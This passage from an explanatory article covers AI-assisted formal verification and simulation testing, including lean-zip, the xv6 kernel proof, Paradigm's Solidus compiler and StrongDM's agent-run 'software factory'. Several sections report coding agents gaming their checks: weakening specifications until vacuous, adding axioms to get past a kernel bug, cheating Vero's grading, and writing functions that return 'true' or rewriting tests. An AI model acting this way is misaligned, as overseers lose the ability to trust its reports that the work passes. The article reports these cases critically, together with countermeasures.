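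The time saved is less certain. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify part of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof assistant, reports that he produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, and that this would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey had to find new proof strategies himself. The reasoning about function calls alone took two days. Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, says that translating 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean took two days of human effort, and estimates that a person would have needed 2.75 years without AI. Nobody did either job without AI for comparison, and Theorem's figure also serves as advertising.

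Verified software may also run more slowly. Langley's decompressor is slow, the algorithms in Vero are simpler, and the compiler described in Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* produces almost three times as much code as the usual one. Agents could later write a faster version and prove that it always gives the same results. De Moura says this is under way for a compression program.

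### De Moura's case for proof

De Moura wants people to rebuild the most important software with proofs, starting with cryptography, databases and the libraries that other programs depend on. He argues that engineers would then spend their time deciding what programs should do, which he thinks has always been the real work. They wouldn't always have to write those decisions as formulas. A slow program that is obviously right can serve as the specification, and an AI model can write a fast version and prove that both always give the same results. For the bill-splitting function, this would replace the comparison on a million random bills with a proof covering every bill.

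He also thinks that proofs help more as systems grow. Two parts can each pass their own tests and still fail together, because each relies on something the other doesn't do. Proving both parts against the same specification of how they interact rules out this failure. This follows logically, but someone has to write the shared specification first, and Vero suggests that agents find it hardest to prove properties that depend on the whole program.

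De Moura's main example is lean-zip. Kim Morrison, at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. The new version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it with little human guidance. De Moura concludes that the barrier to verified software is now the quality of tools such as Lean, rather than AI capability. The ten projects that no agent could finish make this conclusion look premature. He accepts that zlib is simpler than a database and has a clear public description to work from.

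### What lean-zip's theorem covers

The main theorem is that if lean-zip compresses any data smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes (about a gigabyte) at any of its settings and then decompresses the result, the original data comes back. This is the property most users care about, and no number of tests could establish it for every file.

The theorem doesn't cover everything users would expect. Two functions that copied their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It doesn't guarantee that lean-zip can open files compressed by other programs, so the tests from the original library still matter. It also doesn't limit how much time or memory the program uses, or specify what happens when the program is given a damaged file. The one-gigabyte limit is left over from the way Claude constructed the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

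*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a researcher's attempt to break the program soon afterwards. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing would see no sign that the code had proofs. The agent, also a Claude model, set up 16 fuzzers, wrote 48 malicious files by hand and ran several tools that detect memory errors. The fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours.

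They found no memory fault in the code that the theorems covered, but they found a serious one in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program depends on. When a program requests space for *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, because it needs 24 bytes for its own records. The largest number it can hold is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. If a program requests that many bytes, the sum wraps round past zero to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far more into them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the fault, which affected every version of Lean up to then.

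The second fault was in lean-zip itself, in the part that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this part. A ZIP file records how large its contents are, and lean-zip used that figure without checking it. A tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program request more memory than the computer had and crash. The usual unzip program checks the recorded size against the size of the file.

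The clean result for the proved code is impressive, but it is limited evidence about the theorem. These fuzzers checked for crashes and memory faults, and Lean prevents most memory faults in ordinary code even without a proof about compression. A version of lean-zip that returned the wrong data without crashing could have passed most of those 105 million runs.

Better evidence comes from CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved much of it correct in Rocq. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compared what the compiled programs did, so they could detect wrong results as well as crashes. According to the lean-zip post, they found no faults in CompCert's proved optimisations but did find some in the front end, which had no proof. In both programs, the faults found were in code that the proofs didn't cover.

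### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold for the running program. For lean-zip, this includes the proof checker, Lean's compiler and runtime, the operating system and the processor. Programs without proofs also depend on most of these.

Translating between languages can add to what has to be trusted. Fang and Xiong proved properties of Rocq code but ran C++, trusting a tool to convert one into the other without changing its behaviour. In Ma and colleagues' work on Python, the proof covers every input, but the program in the proof is a separate text from the one that runs. They relied on tests to connect the two, running both on at least 100,000 inputs to check that they agreed. For Lean, this check required another translation back into Python, which they call "the weakest link in the guarantee". They also had to assume how the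 surrounding Python functions behave, and tested those assumptions with a fuzzer.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows how a small mismatch can matter. Mathematicians tried for more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and Anthropic's formal proof of it takes 13 million lines of Lean. Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a "proof" short enough to show in a screenshot.

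Trail of Bits used a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean lets an author prove some facts by running compiled code and trusting the answer, so they could prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty. Any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from a contradiction.

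The proof checker had accepted the compiled code's result as an assumption, as the author had specified, so the checker itself was not at fault. Within about three hours, Lean's developers fixed the memory fault that Trail of Bits had reported, and they fixed the mismatch within five days.

A mathematician can avoid this problem by never relying on compiled code in a proof, but a verified program has to be compiled before anyone can run it. If such a program had used this function at such a position, the compiled version could have behaved differently from the program's definition, even if every theorem about that definition was true.

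### Reducing what people have to trust

Several remedies exist, each for a different part of the trusted base. One is to check the same proof with a second, independently written checker. De Moura recommends this, and developers have already written alternatives to Lean's own checker. A mistake in one checker would then matter only if the others shared it. This is a much stronger safeguard than having a second AI model review the proof, because the rules of logic are exact and a checker is small enough for people to examine completely. But a second checker wouldn't have found the fault in Lean's runtime.

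Another check is to list the axioms, the statements that a proof takes as given. Lean does this with a single command. For the false proof of Fermat's theorem, the list contains three standard axioms and a fourth, added because the proof relies on compiled code. The list also shows whether a proof uses `sorry`, a placeholder for a gap to be filled in later.

This matters when agents write the proofs, because they sometimes cheat here too. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished, Vero's grading system rejected 14% because the agent had tried to get round them. Ye and colleagues allow only approved axioms, and they copy an agent's work into a fresh version of the project so that it can't change the specifications. They also look for definitions that behave differently when the program runs than they do in a proof. A list of axioms may not reveal such definitions, so they use fixed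 rules and an AI judge, which is less dependable than a proof checker.

Developers can also extend the proof to the compiled program, either by proving the compiler correct, as with CompCert and Axon, or by proving that particular machine code does the same as the original program. Langley tried the second approach using Amazon Web Services' detailed model of Arm processors. He and several AI models managed it for tiny functions but couldn't get any further, and one of the Arm model's own examples needed more memory than his computer had. Cryptographers have verified machine code for years, but his attempt suggests that AI has not yet made it easy. Such a proof would still depend on the processor model being accurate.

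Testing can cover whatever remains unproved, which made the weekend spent fuzzing lean-zip worthwhile. The proofs already covered the round trip of compression and decompression, so the most useful places to look were the archive code and the runtime. Many programs share the same runtime, compiler and proof checker, so a repair to one of these helps every program that uses it. But the archive code belongs to lean-zip alone, and somebody has to notice that no theorem covers it.

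## Who states what the program must do

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, even of a useless theorem, so it matters a great deal who writes the theorem.

### How a specification goes wrong

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. This specification is too weak. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

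The developer also has to require that each number occur as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only that the same numbers appear in both would allow the output 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3, which is in order but is missing a 3. With both conditions, each list has exactly one acceptable output, which here is 1, 3, 3.

A specification can also be too strong. If it requires each number to be smaller than the next, no program can meet it for a list with two 3s. An agent that tries to prove the program correct will get stuck, so somebody will probably notice.

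A vacuous specification is harder to spot. Suppose the program only has to handle lists without repeats, and the developer writes the assumption that the numbers at any two positions differ. The assumption doesn't exclude the case where both positions are the same, so it also requires every number to differ from itself, which is impossible. The developer can still prove a theorem about sorting under this assumption, but the theorem will apply only to the empty list.

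Weak and vacuous specifications make proofs easier, so a successful proof does not reveal them. Models can also game them, as happened when Tan rewarded models for passing a verifier.

### A theorem about an operating system

xv6 is a small operating system for teaching. Its kernel, which manages memory, files and running programs, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. People wrote it without planning to verify it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they and a large number of Claude Code agents proved a theorem about it in 102 days. The two MIT researchers paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers.

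The work is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated a fifth of that, and agents wrote the rest, which is about 190 lines for every line of the kernel. The seL4 team needed a little over 20 lines per line of kernel. But the xv6 figure includes proofs about the hardware and several user programs, and the xv6 proof goes down to individual machine instructions.

The main theorem is about what appears on the computer's console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may reply only with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers some other commands and combinations of them. For example, a user can save the word "again" in a file, switch the computer off and on, and search the file for the letter "a". The search must then print "again", unless one of the listed errors occurs.

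A statement about a few words on a screen implies that the kernel loads the right programs, keeps their memory separate and recovers its files after a power failure, because the kernel has to do all of this to print them. The theorem holds for every order in which eight processor cores might take their steps.

The proof covers the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Those bytes run on a formal model of RISC-V, an open processor design. RISC-V International, which maintains the design, has adopted the model of the processor core. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote the models of the memory, disk and other devices themselves.

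### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything. A kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator, type the command and see the reply. This test rules out a kernel that always freezes, but not one that freezes once a month.

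The theorem also doesn't guarantee that one program's data stays hidden from another. If the user overwrites the program that reads commands, the console may show anything from then on, although the kernel still protects its own data. The theorem assumes that one processor core's changes to memory become visible to the others in a more orderly way than the RISC-V standard guarantees, so it doesn't cover every chip that follows the standard.

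### Faults in the code and in the model

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in `grep`, the text-search program. When `grep` reached a line of 1,023 bytes or more, it stopped searching without notifying the user.

One of the kernel bugs occurred only when two processes interleaved in a particular way, so ordinary tests could easily miss it. When a process deleted a file, the kernel marked the file's record on disk as free before it had finished with its own copy of that record. In between, a second process could take the record for a new file and delete that file too. Each process then left the other to free the record, so it stayed lost until the next restart.

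Kaashoek and Zeldovich found another fault while specifying the kernel's commands. The `kill` command stops the process with a given number. When given the number 0, it marked an unused slot, and the next process to take that slot died as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules, so a proof that the kernel follows those rules would still have succeeded. But to specify `kill` accurately, they would have had to write that it sometimes kills an unspecified future process, which nobody wants it to do.

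The official RISC-V processor model was wrong too. A RISC-V processor keeps a table of which memory each program may use, and marks an entry when a program uses that memory. In the model, one core could write back an entry that another core had just deleted, which restored it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found this when they couldn't complete a proof, and the model's developers agreed that it was a fault. Later, an agent translating the whole project into Lean found a second fault, in the tool that converts the processor model for use in Lean.

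Kaashoek and Zeldovich also checked their combined model of the machine against an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated chip. Their 77 test cases revealed 35 discrepancies. In the most serious one, their model of the disk carried out requests in the order they arrived, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They changed the model and had to revise the proof.

Smith wrote in 1985 that there was no theory of the link between a model and the world. There is still no such theory here, but a script can compare the model with a real machine in many cases, and people can correct any mismatches it finds.

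### What the people did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich drew up the overall plan and took a large part in designing the layers of the proof and their specifications. They typed 6,058 prompts, about three times as much text as their paper. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and most were requests for an agent to finish a particular proof. In the long ones, they told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed.

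Kaashoek and Zeldovich found agents poor at inventing abstractions. In the file system, for example, the agents described every operation by its effect on blocks of bytes on the disk. The specifications became long and fragile, and the agents couldn't finish the proofs. The agents succeeded after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them describe files, directories and the tree these form.

On several large tasks the agents kept adding definitions and cases for days without getting closer to the goal. Kaashoek and Zeldovich concluded each time that they hadn't understood the problem well enough to state it. They stopped the agent, discarded its work and began again with a more precise goal. Three of these tasks took three attempts. They also learned to give an agent a rough specification that they expected to be wrong. The agent would prove whatever it could, and the places where it got stuck showed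 them what the specification had missed.

Early in the project, agents sometimes weakened a function's specification to make the proof easier, in some cases until the specification was vacuous. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved specifications and proofs into separate files to make clear which files an agent could edit. One agent ran into a kernel bug without recognising it, then altered the kernel's code and added an axiom to get past it.

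Most of the project's specifications did not need careful reading. The 85,030 lines that specify the kernel's functions are only steps towards the main theorem. If two specifications don't fit together, the final proof fails.

To know what the main theorem means, a person has to read 4,627 lines of definitions plus the official processor model, which is more than four times as long. About a third of the 4,627 lines describe what the console may show, and most of the others describe the memory and devices. The kernel itself is not much longer, at 6,657 lines. But the machine description can be reused for another kernel, and it doesn't grow when agents write more code.

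### The crash-safety theorem

Near the end of the kernel proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether all the current pieces of work were finished, so that it could archive the notes on them. They expected it to say yes, but it replied that one piece, the proof that files survive a crash, was unfinished.

Rocq had accepted the proof of a crash-safety theorem, but the theorem was vacuous because it assumed that the computer started every time with a fresh copy of the original disk. Under that assumption, the next start would undo any damage from a power failure, so the theorem did not show whether a user's files would survive.

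The problem appeared in the project's notes as one bullet point in a document that was full of low-level detail and that neither researcher had read to the end. By the time of the paper, the notes were 165,505 lines long. In the finished theorem, the computer restarts with whatever the power failure left on the disk.

The agents had already identified the flaw in their notes, and the person contributed an administrative question. A team could easily have a fresh agent check whether each theorem is vacuous. But one case isn't enough to estimate how many vacuous theorems such an agent would miss.

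### When the code changes

De Millo and colleagues thought real specifications change too fast for proofs to keep up. Any change to xv6's source moves code around in the compiled kernel and breaks proofs that mention its addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated to a new version of the source 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, based on the 25 they could measure.

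The slowest took 12.2 hours, and in that case a new check in the code had changed the specification as well as the addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the project, since one change can affect many files. The old objection is therefore much weaker when the code changes but the specification stays the same, and it has weakened less when people change what they want the program to do.

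### Solidus, a compiler whose code nobody read

Paradigm, an investment firm, went further in July 2026 with Solidus, a compiler for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Paradigm says no person read or wrote any of the compiler's code. Agents, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, worked for more than 1,700 hours, which would have cost about $150,000 at the usual rates.

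So far the agents have built and verified only the second half of the compiler, which translates programs from an intermediate language called Yul into instructions for Ethereum's virtual machine. The theorem guarantees that every program the compiler produces gives the same outputs as the Yul program it came from, apart from details such as running costs. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so Paradigm uses held-out tests to check that Solidus accepts the programs it should.

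Paradigm calls the compiler project "nowhere close to a fully automated effort". The specification had to change because nobody knew at the start exactly what the agents could prove. People judged which changes were acceptable and which would defeat the purpose of the compiler. Paradigm says that when agents made these decisions, the specification tended to drift, or the agents gamed it.

People also suggested a better theorem. A smart contract can call other contracts, and the agents spent days trying to prove that the Yul program and the compiled one would match in every state those other contracts could be in. One person proposed ignoring how the other contracts work and assuming only that they give both programs the same answer to the same call. This theorem was stronger and easier to prove.

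This is Paradigm's report on its own project, without an outside evaluation. But the company is promoting automated research, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much the people did. It expects that agents will probably be able to manage such a project without this help by the end of 2026.

### A public hunt for errors in a specification

The missing half of Solidus would translate Solidity, the language most smart-contract programmers use, into Yul. Proving that translation correct requires a formal description of what Solidity programs do. In practice, the standard compiler, solc, determines what they do, and no formal description existed. Paradigm produced one, called solidity-lean, in Lean. It expected the description to contain many errors and invited the public to find them.

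Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* gives the rules. An entrant submits a small contract and a call to one of its functions. A script runs the call twice, once through solc and the virtual machine and once through the formal description, and compares the returned data, errors, logged events and stored values. If the results differ, an AI agent finds the cause, corrects the description and merges the correction. A later entry that targets the same error scores nothing, because the two results now agree.

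By October 2026, the leaderboard in Paradigm's *Break the Formal Semantics* listed 252 confirmed findings from the top ten entrants alone. Some were gaps, where the description couldn't handle a valid program, and others were wrong answers.

Robinson (2026), in *d204 push-after-dangling-write deep-clears (WS2 residue)*, reported a wrong answer about adding an empty element to the end of a list. The formal description cleared the space for the new element, but the real compiler only increases the list's recorded length, on the assumption that the space is already clear. The two results differ if an earlier operation has left something there. The correction was ready within an hour.

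A hunt like this works well because entrants can check any question against solc, whose answer counts as correct. For the same reason, it can't find a mistake in solc. The corrected specification treats leftover data exactly as solc does, whether or not any programmer wants that. In its own argument for verified compilers, Paradigm cites a compiler bug that led to a theft of more than $50 million in 2023. If solc had a bug like that, entrants would score points for getting it copied into the specification.

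In a companion contest, Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler*, entrants try to make the compiled contracts cheaper to run. Nobody reviews whether a change has broken the compiler. Instead, each entry must satisfy the theorem, which entrants can't alter. Paradigm warns that some may still exploit gaps in the theorem, so the contest also tests the specification.

### Generating specifications from existing programs

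People judged each specification individually for xv6 and Solidus. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a way to avoid this when a team translates a program into another language, makes it faster or reorganises it. The new version should do what the old one did, so a tool can derive the specification from the old program. People check the tool once and can then use it on any number of programs.

Theorem built such a tool for its translation of a Rocq textbook into Lean. It reads a Rocq definition and writes the theorem that a correct Lean translation must satisfy. An agent then supplies the translation and a proof. Agents completed 97% of the textbook's statements by themselves, but most statements build on earlier ones, and six difficult ones blocked another 33. The two days of human effort went into those six, and the agents did the rest.

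People had to decide what "the same" should mean. Under the definition Theorem settled on, two statements are the same if each can be converted into the other and back without loss and their parts correspond. Strict equality was too strong, because Rocq treats identical definitions in two files as different things. Lossless conversion alone was too weak for logical statements, because it makes all true statements equivalent, so "True" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct".

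The tool also had to guard against vacuous proofs. Suppose the source assumes that the real numbers exist and have certain properties, without specifying how they are built. An agent could translate them as an empty set, keep the assumption that the set isn't empty, and use the contradiction to prove any translation correct. Theorem's grader therefore checks how agents fill in such details. A mistake in a generator could affect every program that goes through it, though correcting the generator would remove the mistake from all of them.

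Equivalence is only part of what people want from a translation. Gross (2026), in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, calls the project he led "non-idiomatic", meaning that the result doesn't read like code a Lean programmer would write. The project turned about 6,000 lines of Rocq into some 25,000 lines of Lean.

A new version that is equivalent to the old one also keeps its faults. The Rust version of Bun fixed 128 bugs in the old one, so proving that the two behaved identically would have required the agents to keep all 128.

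Theorem argues that much new work on large programs transforms existing features and could therefore inherit their specifications. The textbook doesn't test this claim, because every statement already had an original. A faster version of the clinic's reminder program could inherit the current one's specification, but a feature that offers cancelled appointments to people on the waiting list could not.

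### Specifications inferred by AI models

When there is no old program to copy, an AI model can infer a specification from documents, code and problem reports. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two round-table meetings, each with 30 to 40 researchers and practitioners. The participants expected getting specifications right to become harder than finding proofs. Developers would have to judge whether an inferred specification captures what users want. This is expert opinion, but it fits what happened with xv6 and Solidus.

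When a model infers a specification from code, it may copy a fault into the requirement, as it may when writing tests from code. The specification can also fall out of date as the code changes.

How well models write specifications is hard to measure. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that most research only checks whether a given program satisfies the specification. This rewards weak specifications. For example, a correct sorting program satisfies "the output is in order", but it also satisfies the weaker "the output is a list".

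A benchmark called CLEVER is much stricter and requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference one. Very few attempts succeed, partly because these proofs are hard. A failed attempt therefore doesn't show that the specification was wrong.

Reference specifications are also scarce. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) drew on the main public collection of specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, and ended up with 26 usable test cases.

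### Testing a specification

Developers can test a specification, even though it doesn't run, by checking which answers it would accept. If a sorting program is given the list 3, 1, 3, a good specification accepts 1, 3, 3 and rejects the empty list, the list 1, 3 and the unsorted original. A specification is too strong if it rejects the right answer and too weak if it accepts a wrong one.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) applies this idea to specifications of Java programs and extends it to the assumptions about the input. The list 2, 1 has no repeats, so the program should have to handle it, but the faulty assumption about "any two positions" excludes it. This one example exposes the vacuous theorem. *Spec-Harness* reports each kind of fault separately, so a developer or an agent can see what to repair.

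*Verus-SpecGym* tested how well agents could turn descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, other leading models on 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models on at most 25.5%. Some specifications left out necessary assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and some rejected correct ones. Models made these mistakes even on problems for which they could write correct code.

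Newer models will probably score higher, but how the benchmark detects mistakes matters as much as the scores. A language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26% of the failures that the benchmark's own evaluator caught. For teams that use generated specifications, testing them on concrete answers looks like a better safeguard than having another model review them.

Someone still has to decide which outputs are correct. Anyone can do this for a program that sorts numbers, but for a new product, the examples used to test the specification may be as uncertain as the specification itself.

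### What only the users can settle

Suppose the clinic wants a list of each day's appointments in order of time. If two patients have appointments at nine o'clock, the sorting specification accepts either order, because both lists are sorted and contain the same appointments. The receptionist may want the patient who needs an interpreter to come first because the interpreter leaves at half past nine, but no earlier program or document contains that fact.

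A machine can still find the question by searching for two programs that both meet the specification but give different lists. It can then show the receptionist a case where they differ. Burns and colleagues recommend research into tools of this kind, which would question users to resolve ambiguities and bring out unstated assumptions. People would then answer questions about particular patients, which is much easier than reading a formal specification. A language model could also guess the answer, and for many small choices its guess might be good enough.

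Sometimes a published standard or an existing program leaves few questions about what a new program must do. A decompressor has to follow the description of its file format, and a kernel has to work on the processor that people have bought. People can still decide that the old behaviour was a mistake, as the xv6 researchers did with `kill`, and then the existing program no longer reliably shows what they want.

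Developers may also disagree about what a specification is for. Xu, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, helped introduce formal verification to experienced smart-contract developers and found three views among them. Some, for example, regarded a specification as a contract between the code and the functions promised to users. These views led developers to write different kinds of specification. Xu warns that without coordination, their proofs can leave gaps between the properties they cover.

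## Simulated services and environments

A program can meet its specification in every test and still fail when the systems around it malfunction. The clinic's program, for instance, sends a reminder twice when the telephone company's confirmation gets lost. Testers can't make the company lose a confirmation on demand, but they can make a simulated service, which is a software copy of the real one, lose confirmations as often as they like.

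A simulator gives the program an environment that responds to its actions, and it lets the tester trigger failures and repeat them exactly. The tester still needs a test oracle, such as the rule that no appointment ever triggers two messages, to judge whether the program behaved correctly.

### Replaying the same accident

Faults that depend on timing are often the hardest to fix. A program fails once on a busy night because two messages crossed while a computer was restarting, then works perfectly when a developer tries to repeat the failure. Deterministic simulation testing makes such failures repeatable:

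1. Developers replace the clock, network and disk with software versions that the simulator controls, and run the real program on top of them.
2. The simulator starts from a random seed, a number from which it calculates a long series of random-looking choices. The same seed always gives the same series.
3. Those choices determine what users request, which messages arrive late or never, and when a computer crashes.
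4. When nothing is due to happen for a while, the simulator moves its clock straight to the next event, so a simulated month may take minutes.
5. The simulator checks the stated rules throughout. If the program breaks one, the developers keep the seed and the version of the code, which together reproduce the whole run.

For the clinic, one seed might produce a run in which the program requests a text message, the service sends it, the confirmation gets lost and the program's computer crashes two seconds later. After restarting, the program finds no confirmation and requests the text again. A developer can rerun that seed to reproduce the same events and record more detail. But once the developer changes the code, the same seed may lead to different events, so the developer also needs to test the repaired program with many new seeds.

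The developers of FoundationDB, a database used at Apple, built their simulator before the database. In one test, the records form a ring that many simulated users rearrange at once. If the database keeps their changes properly separate, the ring stays intact, so the simulator can check the result without predicting the order of the records. The developers also competed to invent failures that exposed the toughest faults. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", cuts off a random group of computers one at a time and then reconnects them in random order.

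FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* reports tens of thousands of simulations every night and estimates that the total is equivalent to about a trillion processor-hours. That estimate is adjusted upward for the severity of the simulated failures, so it doesn't measure actual computing time.

FoundationDB's simulator can't reliably detect slow performance or test third-party code that the database depends on. Several bugs also got into the database because operating systems guaranteed less than its developers believed. The simulated disk was probably built on the same assumption, which would make this a common-mode error.

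### Simulating a whole computer

To make simulation possible, FoundationDB's developers wrote the database in their own extension of C++. Antithesis, a company that sells simulation testing, instead runs ordinary software inside a simulated computer. Pshenichkin's *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?* explains how the company made that computer's behavior repeatable. When a program asks for the time, it gets a value calculated from the work done so far. Each simulated machine uses a single processor core, because the order in which several cores act can vary. Even the processor's count of completed instructions was wrong about once in a trillion, which the engineers had to work around.

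Because every run is repeatable, the search can return to an earlier moment and continue under different conditions, such as a network failure. Other faults listed in Antithesis' *Overview* include killing a process and making the clock jump forward by thirty seconds. Antithesis steers the search towards states it hasn't reached before, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer does. Customers supply the oracle by stating properties, for example that an application must always recover after one computer fails.

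A customer's database can usually run inside the simulated computer, but an outside service can't. Antithesis tells customers to use a mock, a simple stand-in, for anything they cannot package to run there, and offers ready-made mocks of many cloud services. The clinic could therefore test with its real database, but would need a mock of the telephone company's service.

Antithesis (2026) claimed in April that developers who use its product "know they can rely on the code AI generates". This advertising claim could be true only if somebody has stated the right properties and the mocks behave like the real services. Agents can now help with the properties. *We won, what now?*, a talk by Wilson, the company's chief executive, includes a demonstration by Carl Sverre of its tools for having agents write property-based tests and sort the bugs they find.

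### A fault that four fuzzers missed

TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, keeps copies of its data on several computers. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) explains why its simulator checks the internal state of each copy. With three computers, two can go on answering customers while the third is stuck, and a tester outside the system would not notice. The simulator also checks that damaged copies repair one another. If each computer has lost six of nine blocks of data, but every block survives on at least one of them, all three should end up with all nine.

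The company also hired Kyle Kingsbury, whose Jepsen project tests databases from the outside. He found a query that returned nothing when it should have returned a transfer. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains how four fuzzers that run queries, including the simulator, missed this bug.

The database answers a query with two conditions by going through two sorted lists and looking for records that appear in both. If one list is ahead, the database skips forward in the other, and the fault was in this skipping step. To make the results easy to check, the developers had prepared the queries in advance and made each simulated transfer match exactly one of them. Neither list therefore got ahead of the other, and the database never had to skip. The fuzzer reproduced the fault easily once the developers switched to random records and queries and compared the answers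 with those of a detailed model of the database.

Jepsen's *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (2025) reports seven crashes, two safety problems, slow responses when one computer failed, and requests that the database retried forever. TigerBeetle has since addressed everything but the endless retries. Evidently it was worth paying an outsider with different assumptions to test the database, even though TigerBeetle's team already simulated it extensively.

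TigerBeetle's *November in TigerLand* (2024) quotes a warning about relying on the team's simulator, the VOPR. The simulator had become so good that developers were tempted to write code and let it determine whether the code was correct, but "silence of the VOPR doesn't guarantee total absence of bugs". Coding agents work in much the same way, writing code and letting a tool check it. Because the simulator can miss bugs, the team began building Vortex, which runs the finished program on a real operating system, network and disk. TigerBeetle's *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (2025) adds that Vortex covers the client libraries, which customers' programs use to access the database. Vortex can't speed up time, so it tests far fewer situations than the simulator.

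### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls employees' access to company systems. In July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, started a team with two colleagues, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, to find out how far they could get without writing any code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the resulting "software factory", where people neither write nor review code. According to StrongDM, people define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter, and agents then write and check the code until it works.

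The agents soon began to game the tests by writing functions that just returned "true". Because the tests were kept alongside the code, an agent could also rewrite a test to match whatever it had written. The team switched to scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase.

Much of the team's software contains AI agents, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. The team therefore measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, as judged by an AI model, rather than a simple pass or fail. An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the agents run 200 scenarios five times each, and 930 of the 1,000 runs are satisfactory. The 70 failures could be spread across many scenarios, or they could all come from 14 scenarios that fail every time, one of which might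 be removing a dismissed employee's access.

The scenarios need other services to act on, so the team built copies of six: Okta (employee logins), Jira (task tracking), Slack (messaging), and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies. The real services would limit the number of requests, charge for them or treat them as abuse, and some failures would be too dangerous to cause in them on purpose.

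In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking*, Willison (2026) describes a demonstration he saw in October 2025. As he understood it, the team gave coding agents a service's public documentation and had them write a program that imitated the service. Taylor later explained that the team also aimed for complete compatibility with each service's most popular client libraries. In the imitation of Slack, Willison saw simulated employees introduce themselves and then ask for access to other simulated systems.

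StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* says the team compares each copy with the live service until it finds no more differences in behaviour. It does not say how many comparisons this took or how many differences the team found. A copy that is compatible with a client library accepts the library's requests and replies in the right form, but other differences could matter more for StrongDM's product. If the copy of Okta ended a cancelled login at once and the real service took a minute, the product could pass every scenario and still leave a dismissed employee connected.

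StrongDM says its system improves by "iterating against reality", although the agents mostly iterate against simulated copies. These are the company's own claims, and Willison watched a demonstration without testing the product. Neither he nor McCarthy reports how many faults customers found or how the code compares with reviewed code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the AI models writing and judging the code may share blind spots, and that no industry standard sets a minimum satisfaction score.

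McCarthy also suggests a team spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison estimates this at $20,000 a month per engineer and says the approach would interest him much less if it really cost that much.

Dex Horthy's company, HumanLayer, also tried working without reading code, beginning in July 2025, but changed its mind. Horthy (2026) writes in *Why Software Factories Fail* that the trouble comes when agents can't solve a problem and a person has to investigate code that people stopped reading months earlier, while users wait. He now recommends bringing back human review and settling more of the design beforehand so that the review takes less time. He accepts that current benchmarks can't prove his claim that unreviewed code deteriorates. His experience isn't a test of StrongDM's method, but it suggests that a simulator could miss code becoming harder to change while the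 program still behaves well in every scenario.

### What a million clean runs establish

Suppose a team runs its program a million times against a simulated service and sees no failures. Let *s* be the failure rate that the team observed, *S* the rate it would observe after unlimited runs in the same simulator, and *R* the rate in real use. Then

|*s* − *R*| ≤ |*s* − *S*| + |*S* − *R*|

The first term on the right is sampling error, which shrinks as the team adds runs. The second is the difference between the simulator and the world, which more simulated runs will not reduce.

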